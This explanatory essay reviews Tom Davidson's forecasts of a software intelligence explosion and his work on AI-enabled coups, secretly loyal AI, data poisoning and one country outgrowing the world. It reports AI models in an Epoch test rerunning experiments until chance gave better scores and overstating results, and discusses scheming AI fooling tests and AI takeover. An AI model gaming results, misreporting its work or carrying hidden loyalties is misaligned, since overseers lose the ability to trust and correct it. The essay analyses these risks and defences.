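Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32% in a version of the model where AI speeds up research gradually before ASARA arrives, but that version also uses more favourable values for r and the ceiling.

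### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the model, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips without limit, because the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. At any lower value, research has a maximum speed that more or smarter AI researchers cannot raise.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised this objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, they argue, an explosion would stop before software efficiency had improved tenfold. They also point out that, of the fields they examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, which suggests that software progress depends on compute. They call an explosion unlikely but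 don't rule it out, because they know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself.

Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). He calculates that the manufacturing figure would cap software progress at about six times today's pace, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. He finds any cap below ten times implausible, because abundant AI labour could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. The manufacturing estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter.

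He also argues that research needs experiments, and that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more of them. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson points out that the world can run fewer of those than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress has not slowed. This is a good reply, but total computing power was growing throughout that period, so we cannot tell from it what would happen if that growth stopped.

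Davidson settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. The choice within this range matters more than he suggests when he says it makes little difference early in an explosion. By our calculation, if thinking and computing have equal weight and nobody duplicates work, 900 times the labour speeds up research 30-fold at an elasticity of 1, about tenfold at 0.83 and less than fivefold at 0.7. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year despite limited chips.

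Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, think the data are too unreliable to answer the question. Estimates based on counts of published papers put r for language models above 1, but these counts leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as computer vision. Estimates based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget put r close to 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute. Holding compute fixed would therefore divide r by three, which brings all their estimates below 1.

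Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter at the same step, from 4 to 3. Using Ho and Whitfill's cut there and leaving the other steps unchanged lowers the final figure from 1.2 to about 0.5 (our calculation), which changes the median forecast from an explosion to a fizzle.

Ho and Whitfill want experiments to resolve this question. One would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover. Another would test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones, though few organisations could afford the largest runs.

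Davidson made a related concession in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Some new algorithms work well only with more training compute, so progress might be half as fast if that compute stayed constant. This would halve r, which he accepts could plausibly block an explosion. Halving the estimate of 1.2 would give 0.6, but that estimate already includes the 9/16 discount for fixed hardware scale. Replacing that discount with one half gives about 1.05 by the paper's own steps (our calculation). Progress would still accelerate at first, but only for about a twentieth of the way to the ceiling.

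### Training runs and data

Training a leading model takes months, which seems hard to reconcile with software that doubles every 11 days. Eth and Davidson answer that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the new model.

Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of training time by requiring it to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Each halving uses up one extra doubling of software, so in a typical explosion the pace doubles after about six software doublings instead of five. This changes their headline probabilities by at most about two percentage points.

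Companies can also improve a model after training it. In 2023 Davidson co-wrote a study of techniques such as fine-tuning, prompting and giving models tools. A single technique often improved performance in a particular domain as much as using more than five times the training compute, and a few matched the effect of using about a hundred times as much. These gains may run out if the underlying model never changes.

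Davidson's 2026 essay is mainly about data. He does not expect a shortage of data to stop an SIE, because forecasts of one extrapolate improvements that get the same performance from less compute and less data. He takes two other problems more seriously.

AI learns current methods from millions of human-written explanations and examples. When it invents something as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, there will be no such material to learn from, and AI needs far more examples than a person does. It might therefore match human researchers at using existing methods but fall behind them at using its own inventions. AI could write the missing material, but that would take time and computing power.

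The other problem is data quality. Companies now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work or by building exercises from real software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. Davidson admits that much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data, in which case forecasts based on it, including his own, are too aggressive.

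Davidson still expects acceleration, because he thinks these problems make every step harder by about the same amount. If each step takes 50% longer, steps that were getting shorter still get shorter. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. The argument fails if good data becomes steadily harder to make as AI moves further beyond human ability, since each step would then be delayed more than the last. He replies that AI can already learn beyond the human level by trial and error, and that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it.

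He is less confident about the period before ASARA. There is plenty of data on writing code but little that shows good research judgement, and he thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

### How close is AI to doing the research?

Two tests published in October 2026 give different impressions of how near ASARA is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to have AI carry out a whole research project. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

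Both AI models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. People therefore had to check everything, whereas Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that no human checks slow the work. Newer AI models that had probably seen the published method in training still could not match it. These are early results from a single problem, and Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast.

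*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated the narrower skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. On eight machine-learning problems, a model or a human expert decided what to try while the same coding agent did the programming. The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, leading models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

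The tests are compatible, because TasteVal supplies the problem and a reliable score, while a researcher starting a new project often has neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. They also found no truly new idea in 540 of the models' submissions, but the human experts produced none either, so this may reflect the problems more than the models. In METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

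Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI progress would sustain itself. In the model, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself across most of the plausible range for one key input, the return to better researchers. If a third of the money still pays for human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

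## How could a few people, or one country, use advanced AI to take control?

If AI research does speed itself up, the company that automates it first could soon have much stronger AI than anyone else. Much of Davidson's recent work is about what the company's leaders, or their government, could do with that advantage. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argue that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately, even in an established democracy.

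### The people a ruler needs

The argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with its rule.

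The next premise is that AI will be able to do all of this work, including the soldiers' work once it controls good enough robots. Davidson and his coauthors mean systems far beyond those of 2025, better than the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development and political strategy. They expect institutions to replace people with these systems, partly because an army that refuses to automate may lose to one that does.

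A leader has to earn soldiers' loyalty and can lose it, but whoever controls an AI system's training can decide whom it obeys. If it obeys one person, strikes and mass resignations lose most of their force, because AI can do the work instead. After a coup, the new ruler could even use AI to replace the allies who helped, leaving nobody inside the regime with the power to object.

A coup could succeed without a fully automated army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh explains that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Davidson finds this explanation fairly convincing. A minority of loyal machines might therefore be enough if the rest of the army stood aside.

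Elected leaders can also remove the checks on their power gradually, as happened in Venezuela, and this requires no robots. Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, they could watch far more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents. They might also have less reason to keep citizens content. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a country would no longer need an empowered and healthy population to compete with others. The coup report compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off natural resources instead of taxes become less accountable. This gradual route is the most plausible, since it has happened without AI and requires the least advanced technology.

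### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

A head of state could ask for AI that obeys them. The US president already commands the armed forces, so the request might sound reasonable, especially during a crisis with a rival. Davidson thinks it would violate the intention of the Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it. Better instructions are hard to write because orders, law and ethics often conflict. Somebody would have to decide in advance what an automated army does when a president and a court disagree.

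A company executive has no such claim on a country's army, so the main danger in that case is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular actor that is deliberately built into an AI system. Building one into a leading system today would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. Once AI does the research, few colleagues may be left to notice, and a system with a secret loyalty could build the same loyalty into the systems it helps to develop, including those that armies eventually buy.

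Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI that schemes on its own behalf, because a large research effort could help a secretly loyal AI avoid detection, while a scheming AI would have to work out alone how to fool every test. But he also sees serious obstacles. The executive could never be sure that a better test wouldn't expose the plot years later. A real army would also run hundreds of different AI systems, and one company might be unable to control them.

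The strongest AI may also be available to only a few people. The rising cost of training drives competitors out, and companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI progress becomes ten times faster, a three-month lead will equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The initial speed-up from automating research would widen the gap even without a sustained software intelligence explosion. Automation also narrows access within a company, because researchers who have lost their jobs to AI can't use the company's best models or report what executives do with them.

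Each of these conditions makes the others more likely. An executive whose AI researchers openly obey every order can have them build secret loyalties into later systems. A president with exclusive access to superhuman advice can ask how to get loyal AI into the army. And a secretly loyal AI could help its master fully while giving everyone else worse advice, so the master would in effect have exclusive access even when everyone appears to use the same system.

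Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he calls "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives the same figure for AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. Davidson reasons that a few of the steps to a coup are likely, such as a handful of companies controlling the best AI, and that perhaps two others, someone attempting something so extreme and the attempt succeeding, have about a 40% chance each. While explaining this, he noticed that the chances of a coup through a company and a coup through the president might add together, which would raise the total. He thinks autocracies such as China and Russia face a greater risk because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

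### Is a human ruler worse than an AI one?

Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance to AI seizing power for itself, but thinks extra work on coups is worth more because so few people do it. In both threats, AI gains control of important institutions and uses that control against the public. One can also lead to the other. For example, a president who trusts a misaligned AI with the army may succeed in a coup and then lose power to the AI.

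In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson tentatively argues that a takeover by people could be worse than one by AI. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, whereas AI companies train their systems to be helpful and honest and can monitor them much more closely than anyone can monitor a person. He found the AI systems of early 2025 kinder and more patient than most people.

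But a fair comparison involves only the people and AI systems that would actually seize power. If an AI seizes power, its training has clearly failed, but Davidson thinks the training might have failed mostly at making it accept human control, leaving its other values fairly good. A person who seizes a country is more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and may want revenge. Davidson also says the person might not be worse than the AI, because a ruler who feels secure has less need to hurt anyone, and future AI will probably spend much more of its training on tasks that reward success and much less on learning to be kind.

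Several readers pressed that last point when they discussed *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the web forum LessWrong. They argued that AI systems that learn by trial and error often pick up goals their trainers never intended, so a chatbot's good behavior may be poor evidence of how a system that has just overthrown its makers would act. Another objection was that almost no human ruler would want everyone dead, while an AI with strange goals might cause human extinction without specifically wanting it, and that a bad regime might one day fall as long as people survive. One reply was that dictators have needed other people until now, and a ruler who could replace them with more agreeable AI might not keep them alive.

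The extinction objection is the best reason to doubt Davidson's conclusion. It is somewhat weaker if AI lets a dictator rule indefinitely, a concern raised in the coup report, but the people under the regime would still exist.

Whether to work on preventing coups depends partly on how much worse an AI takeover would be than a human one. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it, and that a human ruler would end the race that makes AI takeover likely. Then anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should prefer the human ruler, and preventing coups would do harm. Readers of the coup report raised this objection, which is awkward for Davidson because his own rough estimate of the chance of AI takeover is 10%, the break-even point in this example.

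The main reply is that people attempting a takeover would make AI takeover more likely, for example by training AI to deceive auditors or rushing it into the army. A subtler reply is that if AI seizes a country for someone and actually hands over control, alignment was probably going well, so the coup mostly replaced a future in which nobody took over. A critic answered that misaligned AI might keep a human figurehead as long as one was useful.

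Most safeguards reduce both the risk of a coup and the risk from misaligned AI. Audits can find hidden goals whether or not anyone put them there, and good security makes it harder for either people or AI to tamper with training. The clearest exception is merging all AI development into one project, which might reduce the risk from misaligned AI while making a coup easier.

### Safeguards and their price

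The coup report recommends that AI developers add rules against helping with coups to their model specs, the documents that describe how a company wants its AI to behave. The rules should tell the AI to follow the law and refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI systems. Developers should also let outsiders audit their models, publish what their most capable systems can do, and adopt security measures that apply even to their chief executives. Governments should require these measures by law or contract, give legislators real oversight, and buy military AI from several suppliers. No single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup.

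A powerful leader could remove these protections before attempting a coup. The paper accepts this but expects many coups to be opportunistic, so removing easy opportunities would prevent a lot of them. It also points out that a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own. This helps only if the company is strong enough to refuse changes, and in the AXRP interview Davidson says companies could be in a weak position if a president demanded AI without guardrails.

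AI that always obeys the law has drawbacks too. Some steps toward a coup are legal, and strict rules could make AI less useful, giving leaders an excuse to drop the rules. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, noted that the United States exists because some British colonies broke the law. An army of perfectly law-abiding machines might keep a bad government in power forever. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule could make the existing order too hard to change. He suggested, among other things, that AI should follow its best prediction of how reasonable judges acting in good faith would rule.

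Any design for an automated army will determine whom it supports in a constitutional crisis. Most of Davidson's articles for Forethought since March 2026 have been about AI's character and behaviour, including one on AI that advises people on important decisions and another on hard cases in designing how AI behaves. Choices about AI's behaviour directly affect who holds power if AI takes over jobs in which people can now refuse an order.

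Sharing powerful AI widely makes a coup harder, but it can also arm criminals and hostile states. The report therefore recommends sharing some AI abilities more widely than others. Skill in political strategy should usually be available to everyone. Skill in military research should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing its use. Hacking ability should go first to the people who protect critical systems.

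Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and in June it released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards. Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the jump in ability to exploit flaws was real and about seven months ahead of trend. The restriction closely matches the report's advice on hacking. But it also meant that a private company decided for about two months who could use the model to defend themselves. The report recommends that several independent parties monitor such access because of this kind of risk.

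### One project or several?

Some people have proposed merging Western AI development into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Hadshar, examines the likely effects. Western companies would stop racing one another, but China might speed up in response. The project would be easier to guard than several separate ones, but it would attract more determined spies. It would more clearly concentrate power, because it would have no Western competitor able to expose wrongdoing, would work more closely with the government, and would have less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else.

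The authors conclude that merging would probably be bad, mainly because it concentrates power, but they call this very uncertain. Another argument for having one project, which doesn't depend on racing, is that each additional project is another chance for somebody to build dangerously misaligned AI.

Davidson later told AXRP that a well-designed single project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when little constrained either companies or the president. He still prefers several regulated projects, and thinks even two would bring much of the benefit, because each project could check the other's AI for secret loyalties. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a joint project between governments, but Forethought says it does not currently plan to continue most of that work.

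### Looking for secret loyalties

Davidson set out a research programme on defences in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). He thinks secret loyalties become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. Starting the research before then would give researchers time to improve their defences and learn when the danger is likely to arrive, and would show companies which security measures to build first. How much the research can achieve depends on those measures. Defenders have a strong advantage if a company keeps a tamper-proof record of everything it trains on, but better audits won't help if the company can't guarantee that people are using the model it audited.

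Other researchers have since taken up the problem of secret loyalties. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* describes how the coup report and Davidson's interview about it helped lead that group to work on the problem. A 2026 position paper by Joe Kwon and colleagues, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, calls on the wider machine-learning field to work on it too. It reports that researchers can already train AIs with simple secret loyalties that some audits miss. It also cites a widely used AI model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The paper isn't fully independent support for Davidson, since Kwon's profile at MATS, a research training programme, lists earlier work with Forethought on modelling such threats.

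Kwon and colleagues think it helps defenders that a secret loyalty serves somebody in particular. Investigators can test for loyalty to the fairly small number of people and governments able to arrange one, whereas a misaligned AI could have almost any goal. Catching a culprit also makes it much harder for the same person to try again, but a company that finds one misaligned model may get another from its next training run. And a plot inside one company is unlikely to affect its competitors' AI, so different companies' models can check one another. This last advantage disappears if one company gets far ahead, which is also when exclusive access becomes most dangerous.

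### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might gain control over the rest of the world without a coup or a war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether it could do so by growing faster. Today it couldn't easily, because economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if AI workers set off the feedback loop in his growth models, growth could become faster than exponential. He illustrates this with

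Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two countries that don't trade start with 60% and 40% of world output. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, it has 86%. After a hundredfold growth it has 98%.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%.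 The United States and its allies already have more than half.

The leader would then have to give up a lot of trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, for example, and replacing foreign suppliers would be expensive. Davidson thinks a government might accept this if growth were fast enough to make up the loss within weeks or months.

Davidson considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Japan and China once grew much faster than the United States partly because they could copy what others had invented. American AI companies would also want to sell to countries such as Germany, which have the factories and workers their AI needs, so many of the new robots would be built abroad. Stopping this would take a large government effort against the interests of American companies. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely if a democratic bloc tries to outgrow authoritarian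 rivals, or if a small group has already staged a coup and can block any sales it wants.

A critic commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that other countries would copy the leader's technology too slowly for it to matter. If that technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, a product would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers had spent months taking it apart. Davidson replied that those engineers would have AI too. He conceded that AI six months behind the leader's might not be good enough during a very fast software explosion, but said that once the explosion ended, other countries could get similar AI and catch up while industry was still growing.

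They disagree mainly about how quickly factories and robots can multiply. To go from a quarter of world output to half, a country has to triple its output relative to everyone else's. If every economy follows the same path and doubles once a year, the country needs a head start of about 19 months. If output doubles every three months, it needs less than five months. Davidson expects a one-year doubling time early in the industrial explosion, and at that rate a six-month lead in AI looks too short.

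A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would stay ahead even after others had copied its technology. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these resources. He also doesn't address whether other countries would go to war to stop it.

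Davidson thinks even a single company could conceivably outgrow the rest of the world, though he considers it unlikely. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and a government that didn't intervene. If it began with $1 trillion of factories and equipment and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If it doubled them only once a year, it would have less than $2 trillion after the same nine months.
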